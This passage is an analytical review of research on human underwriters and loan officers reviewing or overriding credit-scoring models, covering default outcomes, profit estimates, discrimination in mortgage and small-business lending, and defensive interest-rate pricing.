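In a broader comparison of nearly 4.5 million loans, Khoei found that 36-month defaults at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 percentage points relative to lenders that used both automated and human underwriting. The increase was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes, low credit scores or large loans relative to the car's value. This analysis does allow the effect of credit score to change over time. However, only 2.2% of the fully automated lenders' pre-pandemic loans had defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at the mixed lenders, so a general fall in defaults could again narrow the gap. These results make it plausible that human underwriters coped better with the pandemic, but they are much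 weaker evidence than the randomised experiment.

### Human underwriters as insurance

The reasoning behind Khoei's study is sound even if her estimates are uncertain. A model learns from the outcomes of past loans, and after a shock it may take a year or more for enough new loans to succeed or fail. Meanwhile, an underwriter can read about layoffs in an applicant's industry, or realise that a good credit score reflects a temporary pause in loan payments. In a 2026 conference poster, Khoei describes people as a safeguard against model failure.

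A lender can treat human underwriting as insurance against model failure. Suppose that using people for some loans costs 20 euros more per loan in a normal year, in wages and weaker decisions, but saves 200 euros per loan in a year when the model fails. The lender breaks even if the model fails in one year out of 11, and loses money if failures are rarer.

The lender also needs enough trained people when the shock arrives. Khoei found that the share of automated loans fell by only 2.6 percentage points after the pandemic began. She suggests that existing underwriters couldn't take on much more work and that hiring and training new ones took too long. A lender that keeps its underwriters fully occupied in normal times saves on wages but has little spare capacity for human review in a shock.

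Lenders may have cheaper ways than human underwriting to protect themselves in a crisis. Khoei believes that underwriters responded to the pandemic by approving smaller loans with shorter terms. A manager could impose much the same limits on an automated system in an afternoon, without waiting for new repayment data. A lender can also pause automated lending. Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, whom Khoei cites, found that online small-business lenders cut back or halted lending in March 2020 as their models became unreliable. These measures require someone to supervise the model as a whole, but not to read each application. Case-by-case review is worth its extra cost in a crisis only if underwriters can tell which applicants the crisis will hurt.

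### Why a contest doesn't measure the value of a check

In all of these comparisons, a person decides instead of the model, but many lenders want to know whether a person who sees the model's recommendation can improve on it.

A lender can't tell whether human review will improve a model's decisions just by comparing the model's accuracy with that of a person working alone. The effect depends on how many of the model's mistakes the reviewer corrects and how many of its correct decisions the reviewer overturns. Suppose the model decides 900 out of 1,000 applications correctly and a person working alone gets 850 right. If that person reviews the model's decisions, corrects 30 of its 100 mistakes and overturns 10 of its correct decisions, the total rises to 920. If the person corrects 30 but overturns 60, it falls to 870.

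Liu's results suggest that human review could either improve or worsen a model's decisions. The officers' soft information predicted repayment, so they might catch mistakes a model makes because it lacks that information. But they also overreacted to conspicuous figures, so they might overrule a model that had weighed those figures correctly. Researchers can find out which effect is larger only by studying people who see a recommendation before they decide. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does this with loan officers at a financial technology company.

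## Loan officers who can override a model's recommendation

Chen and colleagues studied a lender in Zhejiang, China, that has tried three ways of deciding on small-business loans. It relied on loan officers alone from 2016 to 2020 and on a model alone from 2021. In mid-2023 it hired experienced officers from other financial institutions and gave them the final say over the model's recommendations.

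The lender had two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer always cover a high risk by charging more. Growing competition led it to seek a wider range of customers, and it expected soft information to matter more for them.

### From the model's report to the officer's decision

A business owner applies through the company's app, its website or a branch, and a customer officer from the sales side helps with the form. The model assesses the risk from more than 20,000 variables, including data from the central bank's credit registry and records of personal spending. Its report recommends approval or refusal, with an amount, an interest rate and a term. It includes these figures even when it recommends refusal, to guide an officer who decides to lend anyway.

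The company assigns each application to a loan officer at random. The loan officer meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the customer officer, then decides whether to lend and on what terms. The loan officer must also write down the reasons for the decision and any new information from the meeting. An approved borrower gets a credit line and draws on it four times on average.

Random assignment stops officers from choosing their customers, but it doesn't provide a comparison with the model, because every application goes to an officer. Chen and colleagues therefore had to estimate what the model would have earned alone. From the 28,198 loans that the company approved in 2024, they excluded loans with payments not yet due, loans with incomplete records and a few others, which left 18,490 loans from 24 officers. Refused applications are missing because Chinese privacy law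 doesn't allow the company to keep them.

### Larger, cheaper and longer loans

The officers were more generous than the model in every respect:

| Average per loan | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

They also approved many applicants whom the model would have turned away. In 61% of the sample, the model had recommended a refusal.

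The officers' decisions earned an average of 1,044 yuan more per loan, a gain of about 9%. The average officer approved 792 loans in 2024, so if the estimate is right, each officer added roughly 827,000 yuan a year before subtracting wages. But the officers' changes lowered the estimated profit on about 43% of the loans.

The officers' extra profit came from lending more. They earned less on each yuan of credit, with average profit at 8.1% of the average credit limit, compared with 9.5% under the model. The profit calculation also discounts repayments at the low rate banks charge each other. A lender that pays more than that for its funds, or has little left to lend, would gain less from larger loans.

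### Estimating what the model would have earned

The estimate depends on how much each borrower would have drawn under the model's terms. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers draw in proportion to their credit limit. In their worked example, the model recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, and the officer allowed 200,000 at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000, and the lender earned 5,933 yuan. Because the model's limit was half as high, the researchers assume the borrower would have drawn 50,000 yuan under it, earning the lender 3,491. On that assumption, the officer's change added 2,442 yuan.

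Yet the borrower could also have drawn 100,000 yuan under the model's limit. If the borrower had drawn that much at the model's higher rate, the lender would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer's decision would have cost it about 1,050 yuan.

Chen and colleagues consider this alternative unrealistic because, in their data, each additional yuan of credit limit goes with about 0.90 yuan of additional borrowing. But this may be partly because officers set higher limits for customers who plan to borrow more. When they repeated their analysis under the alternative assumption, the effects of what helps and hurts officers were weaker but in the same direction. They do not report how the average gain changes.

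Liu, who had earlier studied loan officers at another Chinese lender, raised a more serious objection in a conference discussion of Chen and colleagues' work. The method assumes that the same borrowers would have defaulted even if the model had recommended a smaller loan, a higher rate or a shorter term.

Suppose the model recommends 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower could have repaid the smaller loan but defaults on the larger one. If the lender loses 20,000 yuan, the method assumes that it would have lost 10,000 on the model's loan. The method therefore attributes only half of the loss to the officer, who caused all of it. As Liu pointed out, the assumption also implies that the model's recommendations contain no extra information about default risk, which is hard to reconcile with the model's purpose.

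Under the same assumption, that a larger loan would have been just as safe, an officer who lends less than the model recommended is usually counted as having lost profit. For some of the 43% of loans on which officers seemed to do harm, lending less may therefore have been sensible.

About 16% of the loans in the sample had a payment at least ten days late, which the company counts as a default. Chen and colleagues got mostly similar results when they excluded these loans, but these are the loans on which an officer's generosity could have done the most damage.

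The lender rarely loses the principal. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates to shame the borrower into paying. An oversized loan can therefore hurt a family badly and still count as profitable.

The estimate could also be too low. For loans that the model would have refused, Chen and colleagues assume that the lender would have lent the money to someone else at the previous month's average rate. If the lender had money to spare, refusing those applicants would have earned it nothing, and the officers' contribution would be larger. Because the error could go in either direction, the gain of 1,044 yuan is a rough guess. Liu suggested improving it by estimating how default risk changes with a loan's size, rate and term, then predicting the losses under the model's terms.

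If the model did reject so many profitable borrowers, the lender might also get much of the gain by making the model less strict, without a meeting.

### What made officers' changes better or worse

Chen and colleagues were mainly interested in when officers do well or badly. They looked for features that go with a higher or lower contribution from the officer, after controlling for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. Here are their results, converted into yuan per 100,000 yuan that the borrower drew:

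| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer notes support from the borrower's family | 12.7% | +460 |
| Officer explains a lawsuit or an odd cash flow | 15.0% | +440 |
| Officer writes long comments | 25.3% | +366 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +219 |
| Officer discusses the prospects of the business | 14.1% | +215 |
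| Officer decides during the busiest hours | 25.6% | −233 |
| Officer decides just before or after a holiday | 5.0% | −385 |
| Officer requests documents the model has already processed | 17.6% | −481 |
| Customer officer works in a remote province | 12.6% | −596 |
| Officer is behind on the day's approvals | 41.1% | −700 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5.0% | −998 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1,465 |

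The positive results all involve soft information, which the researchers took from the officers' written comments. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had grown because of a home renovation that was now finished. This fits Liu's earlier finding that officers ask questions when they see odd figures. But the comments come only from approved loans, so they are mostly favorable. Liu expects this to exaggerate the benefit of soft information.

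Personal ties and approval targets had larger effects. The company displays each officer's progress on a big screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made less profitable changes. Officers also did worse with borrowers from their home province, whom they might be expected to understand better. In remote provinces, officers rarely visit the customer officers who prepare the applications, so they are less likely to discover a misleading one. Liu thinks the missing refusals may make the study understate the harm from ties and targets, which makes these findings somewhat more reliable than those on soft information.

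The evidence on algorithm aversion is less direct. Chen and colleagues argue that a model is better than a person at assessing a borrower with several loans, and the officers' screen marks such cases. Officers who change the terms anyway may trust themselves too much. One officer told the researchers that those with more than ten years' experience had better judgement than the model. But the loss on these loans might only mean that people find them hard to assess. The other sign of aversion is asking for documents that the model has already processed. This could be ordinary care, and its effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers considered all 12 features together.

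Those features and the control variables explain only about 3% of the variation in officers' results. They describe average tendencies, and a manager could not use them to tell whether a particular override was good.

### The July 2024 change in staff evaluation

In the first half of 2024, the company had no formal policy holding officers accountable for the quality of their loans. From 1 July, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months.

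Some losses shrank between the first and second halves of the year. Per 100,000 yuan drawn, the loss on borrowers from the officer's home province fell from 1,569 yuan to 306, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the loss linked to remote provinces fell from 884 yuan to 203. Officers also seemed to make better use of what they learned, since the gain from information about family support rose from 204 yuan to 787.

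Other problems got worse. The loss when officers were behind on approvals grew from 597 to 937 yuan, perhaps because half of their evaluation still depended on the number of loans. The loss on borrowers with other loans grew from 1,324 to 1,718 yuan. Busy hours had made no difference in the first half of the year but cost 603 yuan in the second. Chen and colleagues suggest that officers who are held responsible for defaults rely less on the model and find each decision more tiring.

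The new policy may not have caused all of these changes, because it applied to every officer at once, with no comparison group. At about the same time, the company also separated the lending department from the department that brings in customers. One executive had managed both, so the split alone might have reduced the pressure to approve weak applications. The sample for the second half is also smaller, with 7,115 loans compared with 11,375, probably partly because more of the later loans still had money outstanding. That would make the remaining loans less typical.

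### A randomised slider for trade credit

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) had the control group that Chen and colleagues lacked. It studied trade credit, in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. The suppliers all used Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time. The platform turns this prediction into a credit score and a recommended credit line.

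The researchers designed a slider that let suppliers move the recommended credit line up or down to reflect their expertise and private information. They gave it to a random half of 428 suppliers, who together had almost 500,000 customers. The other half saw only the model's recommendations but could still lend more or less than recommended, so the experiment measures the effect of adding to the discretion suppliers already had. After the slider arrived, the gap between recommended and actual credit grew by 18% more among suppliers who had it than among those without it.

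Suppliers used the slider to move credit from some customers to others, but it did not lead them to lend more overall. The average increase was much larger than the average cut. Their customers' later payments and credit scores improved more than those of the control group.

All of this improvement came from very opaque private firms, which had neither public financial statements nor social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference to credit risk for publicly listed customers or for private ones with a social media account. Here a person helped only when the model had very little information, although lenders traditionally regard small private firms in general as well suited to human judgment.

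When suppliers competed for a customer, those with the slider took on worse credit risks than the control group, but their orders grew more. A bank that judged overrides only by defaults would count these overrides as mistakes. They may have been reasonable for the suppliers, because suppliers also profit from the goods they sell, while the model predicts only late payment.

This experiment provides stronger evidence than the Chinese study does that people can improve on a model's recommendations. But it is harder to apply to bank loans, because trade credit is short-term and has no explicit interest rate, and a supplier may know its customers from regular business. The experiment ran for a fairly short time, on a model that is now at least seven years old. Costello served on the platform's advisory board.

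### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

To override well, an officer has to recognise which recommendations are wrong. In *The Power of Disagreement* (2025), Tian Lu, an information systems researcher at Arizona State University, and his colleagues describe a field experiment that tested whether seeing an algorithm's reasons helps. People evaluated loan applications together with the algorithm, with either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either with or without the algorithm's reasons. Joint decisions were better than those of people alone or the algorithm alone, though the size of the gain varied across the four conditions.

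Lu explained in an interview, Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), that the algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from the few cases it got wrong. Evaluators who saw its reasons did not disagree with it much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree.

Inconsistencies in the algorithm's reasoning helped evaluators most. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm might recommend refusing a loan but list a steady income and a spotless repayment record as the main factors, which would give an evaluator a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm more when their own way of judging applications differed from its method, but those disagreements did not improve the results.

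Overriding the model too often made decisions worse. If a model gets 900 out of 1,000 applications right, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who overrides 150 decisions and is correct on 60 of them lowers the total to 870. If wrong approvals and wrong denials cost the same, overrides help only when more than half of them are correct. That becomes harder to achieve as models improve, because there are fewer mistakes to find.

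According to Lu, the joint decisions reduced false rejections without significantly increasing false approvals. He gives no figures in the interview, so a lender can't tell from it whether the improvement would cover the evaluators' wages.

Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* describes an experiment at a large Asian microloan company. The experiment varied how much information evaluators had and whether they saw the machine's explanations. Evaluators who had both a large amount of information and the explanations significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. Those who had only one of the two did not improve on the machine's decisions.

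*1 + 1 > 2?* also reports more accurate predictions, so it is less likely that defaults fell just because stricter evaluators refused more people. Lu and Zhang believe the combination prompted evaluators to think again. An explanation drew their attention to a factor they had not considered, and they connected it with other details they had overlooked in the file.

Lu and Zhang conclude that machines can manage borderline cases and that people contribute most when a case's features form no consistent pattern. This calls into question the practice of referring applications to a person because the score is close to the cut-off. Lu worked on both experiments, so they are not fully independent evidence, and other researchers would need to repeat the result before lenders redesign their referral rules around it.

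Reviewers may also choose not to look at a model's reasons. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, asked participants to act as loan officers and decide on real $10,000 loans from a US lender. When their bonuses depended on repayment, participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know whether the AI penalised applicants for race or sex. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have given them new information and made their decisions more accurate. A lender that wants its officers to use a model's reasons should probably show them by default.

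### Overrides that software can predict

Manual changes to credit ratings are also common in commercial banking, where loans are larger and defaults rarer. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, examined 37,449 ratings that a large US bank gave to 4,414 business customers between 2010 and 2018. A scorecard first rated each customer's risk from 1 (low) to 15 (high). A manager then reviewed the file and could change the rating. Managers often did, sometimes by a lot, such as raising a 7 to a 13.

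Most of the changes at the US bank were towards higher risk, whereas reviewers in Zhejiang leaned towards generosity. The US bank judged its rating managers by how much risk it took on and left the search for new business to separate loan officers, while the Chinese lender cared a great deal about the number of approvals. In both cases reviewers leaned in the direction their employer rewarded, though two lenders are not enough to prove that the rewards were the reason.

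Harding and Vasconcelos then trained algorithms to imitate the managers, using the information in the bank's files. The algorithms reproduced the managers' choices with more than 95% accuracy, relying mainly on financial figures and less on qualitative information, such as how well the customer's business was managed.

Much of what looked like intuition therefore followed a pattern that the bank could have built into its scorecard. This doesn't show that the pattern was a good one, because the researchers chose not to test whether the managers' ratings predicted defaults better than the scorecard did, partly because the data contained only 359 defaults. Some of the changes also depended on who the manager was, which is hard to justify if two managers would rate the same company differently. And an algorithm that imitates managers still needs someone to assess the quality of a customer's management.

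### How customers respond to a banker's involvement

Giving a person the final say can also affect what customers do with a model's output. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with investment advice at a large European savings bank, comparing advice from an AI alone with AI advice over which a human banker had the final say.

The bankers did not make the advice worse, contrary to the worry that people spoil good recommendations. Customers were also more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. A banker's review can therefore be useful even if it doesn't change the quality of good advice, but it could also lead more customers to act on poor advice.

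Loan applicants usually need no persuasion to accept a loan, so lenders have less to gain from this effect. It might matter when a bank offers less than the customer asked for, or suggests not borrowing at all.

### When an override is likely to help

An override is most clearly justified when the reviewer has information the model lacks. Costello and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they assigned discretion at random and found that it reduced credit risk only for customers about whom the model had almost no data. The Chinese officers' comments fit this pattern. An officer who can name the missing fact, or point to a contradiction in the model's reasons, has a much better case for an override than one who has only long experience.

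How the officer got the information also matters. In Zhejiang, officers made slightly better decisions when an existing client had referred the borrower, but much worse ones when they shared a home province with the borrower. An officer close to a borrower may know more but also want to be kind. A lender could use that officer's knowledge and have a colleague make the decision.

Incentives can undo the benefit of good information. In Zhejiang, officers who were behind on approvals made worse changes, and in the US car-loan experiment, underwriters had reasons to favour loans that were bad for the lender. Making officers responsible for defaults seems to reduce favouritism, but the mixed results after July 2024 suggest it can also make them more tired and less willing to accept a model's correct recommendations. The evidence on fatigue is observational and the effects are modest, so it supports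 giving officers enough time more strongly than it supports any particular workload limit.

Good overrides are also rare if the model is accurate. When officers depart from a model in most cases, as they did on the approved loans in Zhejiang, the lender needs to find out whether the model is too strict or the officers are too generous. It could test this by applying the model's terms to a small random share of the cases where an officer wants to lend more. Repayments on those loans would show what the model's terms earn, which Chen and colleagues could only estimate.

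## Effects of human review on discrimination and interest rates

Overrides can be profitable on average and still be unfair to some applicants. Reviewers might correct a model that disadvantages women or minorities, or they might add their own prejudices to a model that treats everyone alike. Lu's finding that evaluators and an algorithm together reduced false rejections doesn't show whether review reduces discrimination, because the total can fall while one group still receives a disproportionate share. Review can also change the price of a loan, and a borrower who pays more after review has a fair complaint unless the review revealed a higher risk.

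### A lending game with biased advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals correct a biased model. The researchers recruited 1,411 people who work in hiring or banking in Italy and Germany, 705 of them in banking.

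The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier played a trust game. Each received a loan worth 4.30 euros, which then tripled in value, and could return any amount to the lender or keep it all. On average they returned slightly more than they had borrowed. The researchers trained two models on the results to pick out the 30% of applicants who returned the most. The "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

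In the banking version, the fair model had an accuracy of 0.845 and the generic model 0.917, so leaving out gender and nationality meant about seven more mistakes per 100 applicants. Both figures are less impressive than they look, since a model that rejected every applicant would have been right 70% of the time. The researchers also did not set aside a separate group of applicants for a final test. The professionals judged people from the same pool of 528, so the advice they got was probably better than it would have been for new applicants.

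Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third of the professionals decided alone, about a third saw the fair model's grades, and about a third saw the generic model's grades. Each banker earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had returned, which gave them a reason to choose well. The researchers told users of the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

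The warning made no measurable difference. Professionals followed the two models equally often, but neither very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned more by following the model's recommendations.

Even this weak influence changed who received loans. Professionals who decided without a model favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, which strongly favoured men. The fair model did not reduce the bias against Italians.

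The professionals said which gender and nationality they preferred before they saw any applicants. These preferences affected their choices as much with a model as without one. The researchers found no sign that prejudiced reviewers used fair advice as a neutral starting point and then discriminated more precisely, as they had worried might happen.

Professionals who knew about the generic model's bias may have followed it anyway because it predicted repayment better than the fair model, and the bankers' pay depended on repayment. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people described a similar conflict at work and said they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary, concludes that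 individual reviewers are not enough and calls for continuous monitoring of the decisions that people and models make together.

The experiment is good evidence that biased advice can sway professionals who know about the bias. It is much weaker evidence of how much discrimination reviewers cause in real lending. A trust game measures whether people return a few euros to a stranger when nothing obliges them to, whereas borrowers are bound by a contract and may fail to repay because they lose their jobs. The professionals also couldn't question applicants or refuse both members of a pair, and the main results combine hiring with lending.

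### Mortgage overrides and race

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, examined nearly nine million real US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019. All had gone through one of three automated systems that serve government-backed mortgage programmes. These systems are not allowed to consider race or ethnicity, or stand-ins for them such as a zip code. They only make recommendations, and an underwriter at the lender makes the final decision.

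| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System does not recommend approval | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender refuses | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Lender departs from the system's recommendation | 8% | 15% | 10% | 8% |

Most of the gap in refusal rates between Black and White applicants is already present in the system's recommendations. If every lender had followed them, the refusal rate would still have been about nine percentage points higher for Black applicants than for White applicants, close to the gap in the lenders' actual decisions. On average, Black applicants had lower credit scores, lower incomes and larger loans relative to the value of the home. Bhutta and colleagues note that earlier discrimination, for example by employers, may have caused some of these differences.

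Lenders refused roughly 578,000 of the applications that the system accepted (about 7%) and approved roughly 227,000 of those it did not accept (about 40%). Both kinds of override slightly disadvantaged minority applicants. Among applications the system had accepted, lenders refused Black applicants 1.8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and other recorded characteristics. The difference was 3.0 points among applications the system had not accepted.

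*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of referral systems, warns about high-side overrides in particular. In its example, a model's output favours approval but with low confidence, so the system refers the case to a person, who refuses it. If such refusals correlate with race or sex, the referral leaves the applicant worse off than the model alone would have. The mortgage figures show that lenders often refuse applicants whom a system would accept, and do so somewhat more often when the applicant is Black, Hispanic or Asian.

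Across both kinds of override, the unexplained gap was 2 percentage points for Black applicants, 1.4 for Asian applicants and about 1 for Hispanic applicants. If unequal treatment caused the whole gap for Black applicants, it would account for about 13,500 refusals among the 676,000 Black applications in the data. A study of lending in the early 1990s found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants. The published version, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), reports the same estimate of 1 to 2 points.

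Bhutta and colleagues argue that even this overstates discrimination, because underwriters see information missing from the data, such as an applicant's savings. To check, they compared the automated systems' recommendations for Black and White applicants with the same recorded characteristics. The systems were 1.5 percentage points less likely to recommend approving the Black applicants. Since the systems ignore race, they must have been responding to risk factors missing from the data. The gap was close to zero for Hispanic and Asian applicants, so this explanation works less well for them.

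The researchers also measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was, using only its decisions on White applicants. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points in the strictest third of lenders, compared with 0.7 in the least strict third. Loans from stricter lenders also performed better, even among borrowers with similar recorded characteristics. A lender that demands larger savings from everyone would produce this pattern without considering race. But a lender that refuses more people at its own discretion also has more opportunities to discriminate, and the comparison doesn't rule out discrimination.

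The gap was larger at FinTech lenders, by 1.9 percentage points for Black applicants, even though applicants there rarely meet anyone. If prejudiced underwriters were the main cause, it should have been smaller. FinTech lenders still employ underwriters, so this isn't a clean comparison of people with machines, but it suggests that less personal contact isn't enough to make lending fair.

Unequal treatment may be more common in the help that staff give. Lenders often attributed the extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify. In a separate survey of people who had obtained a mortgage, 21% had to redo paperwork because of processing delays. Black borrowers were 9.6 percentage points more likely than comparable White borrowers to have had to do this, and 4.5 points more likely to have had their closing postponed, which can make a buyer lose the promised interest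 rate or even the house.

These results matter for the design of human review because staff can treat applicants unequally without overriding any decisions, for example by helping one applicant find a missing payslip and letting another's file lapse. A bank that compares only its overrides by race would miss this, so it would also need to compare how often staff asked each group for more documents and how long each group waited.

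### Automation and Black-owned firms

Automation appears to have helped minority borrowers more in the Paycheck Protection Program, through which US lenders gave small businesses government-guaranteed loans during the Covid-19 pandemic. The lenders bore no credit risk but chose which firms to serve. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) found that Black-owned firms got these loans mainly from automated FinTech lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. When traditional banks automated their loan processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose.

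An early version of the study, *Racial Disparities in Access to Small Business Credit*, compared firms with the same zip code, industry, loan size and approval date, among other characteristics, and found that Black-owned firms were 12.1 percentage points more likely than other firms to borrow from a FinTech lender. According to a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Racial Disparities in Paycheck Protection Program Lending* (2021), Black-owned firms were least likely to get their loans from small and mid-sized banks, where staff had the most room for subjective decisions.

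Prejudice is only part of the explanation that Howell and colleagues give. They also find that automation let banks make smaller loans and serve a wider area. When each application takes up an employee's time, a bank has reason to prioritize large loans and nearby customers. Firms that need small loans then miss out even if no employee is prejudiced, and if many of those firms have Black owners, the cost of human review creates a racial gap.

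The banks did not automate at random, so other changes at the same time could have contributed to the increase. Howell and colleagues report that differences in how firms applied, and in their existing bank relationships, performance and fraud rates, can't fully explain the disparities. The programme was also an unusually poor setting for human judgment because the government had taken on the credit risk. An employee who could tell good borrowers from bad ones added little, but manual review still brought delay and bias. In ordinary lending, a bank has to weigh that delay and bias against any losses its reviewers prevent.

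The two US studies are compatible. Mortgage lenders start with a standard outside recommendation and work under close scrutiny, so they have less room for prejudice than bank employees had when deciding whose emergency loan to process first. Automation is therefore likely to reduce discrimination most where staff had the most unchecked discretion.

### Interest rates after verification at LendingClub

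In the mortgage data, Black borrowers paid about 0.01 percentage points more interest than similar White borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid about 0.02 points more. These unexplained differences amount to only $1 to $2 a month on a $200,000 loan. Human review may matter more for unsecured personal loans, where interest rates are higher and vary more.

*Second Opinions*, a 2026 conference poster by Woo, Kim and Ryu, studies LendingClub, a US online platform that arranges personal loans. LendingClub verified the information of some borrowers after its algorithm had assessed them. Using loan data from 2007 to 2020, Woo and colleagues matched verified borrowers with unverified ones who had identical observable credit profiles. Verified borrowers paid higher interest rates, and the increases predicted default beyond what the algorithm had predicted.

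Woo and colleagues conclude that human screeners spotted risks that the algorithm missed, although both had the same information. The researchers acknowledge that screeners may also have raised rates out of caution.

The abstract of *Second Opinions* says that verified borrowers paid "significantly higher" rates but doesn't say how much higher. In a large sample, even a very small difference can be statistically significant, as the mortgage gap of 0.02 points was. An extra 0.02 points would hardly matter to a borrower, but an extra two points on a three-year loan of $10,000 at 14% would cost about $350.

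The conclusion also depends on LendingClub having chosen at random which borrowers to verify. According to the poster, the platform "also" selects some borrowers at random when no further review is required, which implies that it verified others for a reason. If the data mix the two groups, verified borrowers could be riskier from the start. Suppose two applicants have the same credit score and both report earning $90,000, but one claims to earn it as a part-time cashier. Matching on the credit profile would treat them as identical, although a sensible platform would check the cashier. Woo and colleagues describe the variation as "plausibly exogenous", which is a more cautious claim than random selection.

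It is also unclear whether a person reviewed the price. *How Disruptive is Financial Technology?* (2026) reports that algorithms at LendingClub and its competitor Prosper give each application a risk rating, which determines the interest rate. If an employee discovered that an applicant earned $60,000 instead of $90,000 and corrected the figure, the algorithm would produce a higher rate. The employee would have improved the loan's price without judging the price itself, and would have had new information, contrary to the poster's explanation.

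The algorithm may have caused some of the difference. It uses risk factors beyond credit history, debt, income and employment, and some of these may be missing from the matched profiles. If the algorithm had already set a higher rate for the riskier borrower in a matched pair, and LendingClub was also more likely to verify that borrower, the extra interest would predict default even if human review contributed nothing.

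Because higher rates can cause defaults, Woo and colleagues also use a shock to LendingClub's funding in 2016, which changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to individual borrowers. They conclude that the increases mainly reflect existing risk. The method works only if the shock affected defaults through interest rates alone. A platform that is short of funding may also tighten its standards or attract different borrowers, and either change would affect defaults directly.

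The poster therefore gives a reason to look for a price effect, but it isn't yet good evidence that human reviewers price loans better than an algorithm. LendingClub, or any lender, could get better evidence by recording, for each verified loan, the model's rate before the check, any fact the employee corrected, and the final rate. Any difference between the final rate and the rate the model gives with the corrected facts is the reviewer's own adjustment.

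### Risk correction and defensive pricing

Woo and colleagues explain the element of caution with a model in which a reviewer suffers more from charging too little than from charging too much. The reasoning is easy to follow in a simple version. Suppose a reviewer isn't sure what rate would fit a borrower's risk. Let U be the cost to the reviewer of each percentage point below the right rate, O the cost of each point above it, and p the probability that the right rate is below the one the reviewer has chosen. Raising the rate slightly adds an expected cost of O × p and saves U × (1 − p). The reviewer stops when the two are equal:

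p = U / (U + O)

If a default on an underpriced loan causes the reviewer three times as much trouble as an overcharged customer, p is 0.75, and the reviewer picks a rate that is three times as likely to be too high as too low. If the reviewer's best guess is 14% and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point, that rate is about 14.7%. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the borrower pays roughly $117 extra because the reviewer wants to avoid blame.

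The surcharge grows with the reviewer's uncertainty. With a standard deviation of two points, the same reviewer would charge about 15.3%. Recent immigrants and young people often have short credit histories, so a cautious reviewer might charge them more than others with the same expected risk, even without any hostility towards them. None of the studies here measures how often this happens.

Even if higher rates predict default, reviewers may still be pricing defensively, because they can be right that a borrower is riskier and still charge too much. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 at 14%. Five borrowers repay nothing and the rest repay in full, so the lender collects $108,300, a return of 8.3%. In a second group of 100, reviewers correctly detect more risk and raise the rate to 17%, and six borrowers default. The lender collects $109,980, a return of almost 10%. A rate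 of about 15.2% would have kept the return at 8.3%, so 1.2 points of the three-point increase cover the additional risk and 1.8 points are an overcharge.

Comparing profits in this way can separate the two parts of a rate increase, as long as the higher rate didn't cause the extra defaults. The lender should deduct the cost of the check and any extra return it deliberately seeks on riskier loans. If verified loans still earn more than unverified ones, borrowers are paying for the reviewer's caution.

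*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) applied a profit test to 79,251 personal loans that a US platform approved and priced with no human involvement. Loans to women earned an annual return of 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while those to White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. Women therefore paid too much for their risk compared with men, and Black borrowers paid relatively little for theirs. The platform's practice of seeking higher returns from riskier borrowers can't explain these gaps, because men and Black borrowers were among the riskier groups.

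Coots and colleagues had to infer race and gender from names and addresses, and they had no access to the platform's risk scores. When they trained a similar model on the same data, it overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender corrected the errors, but US fair-lending law forbids lenders to use them. The Joint Research Centre's models involved a similar trade-off, since the one without gender and nationality was less accurate.

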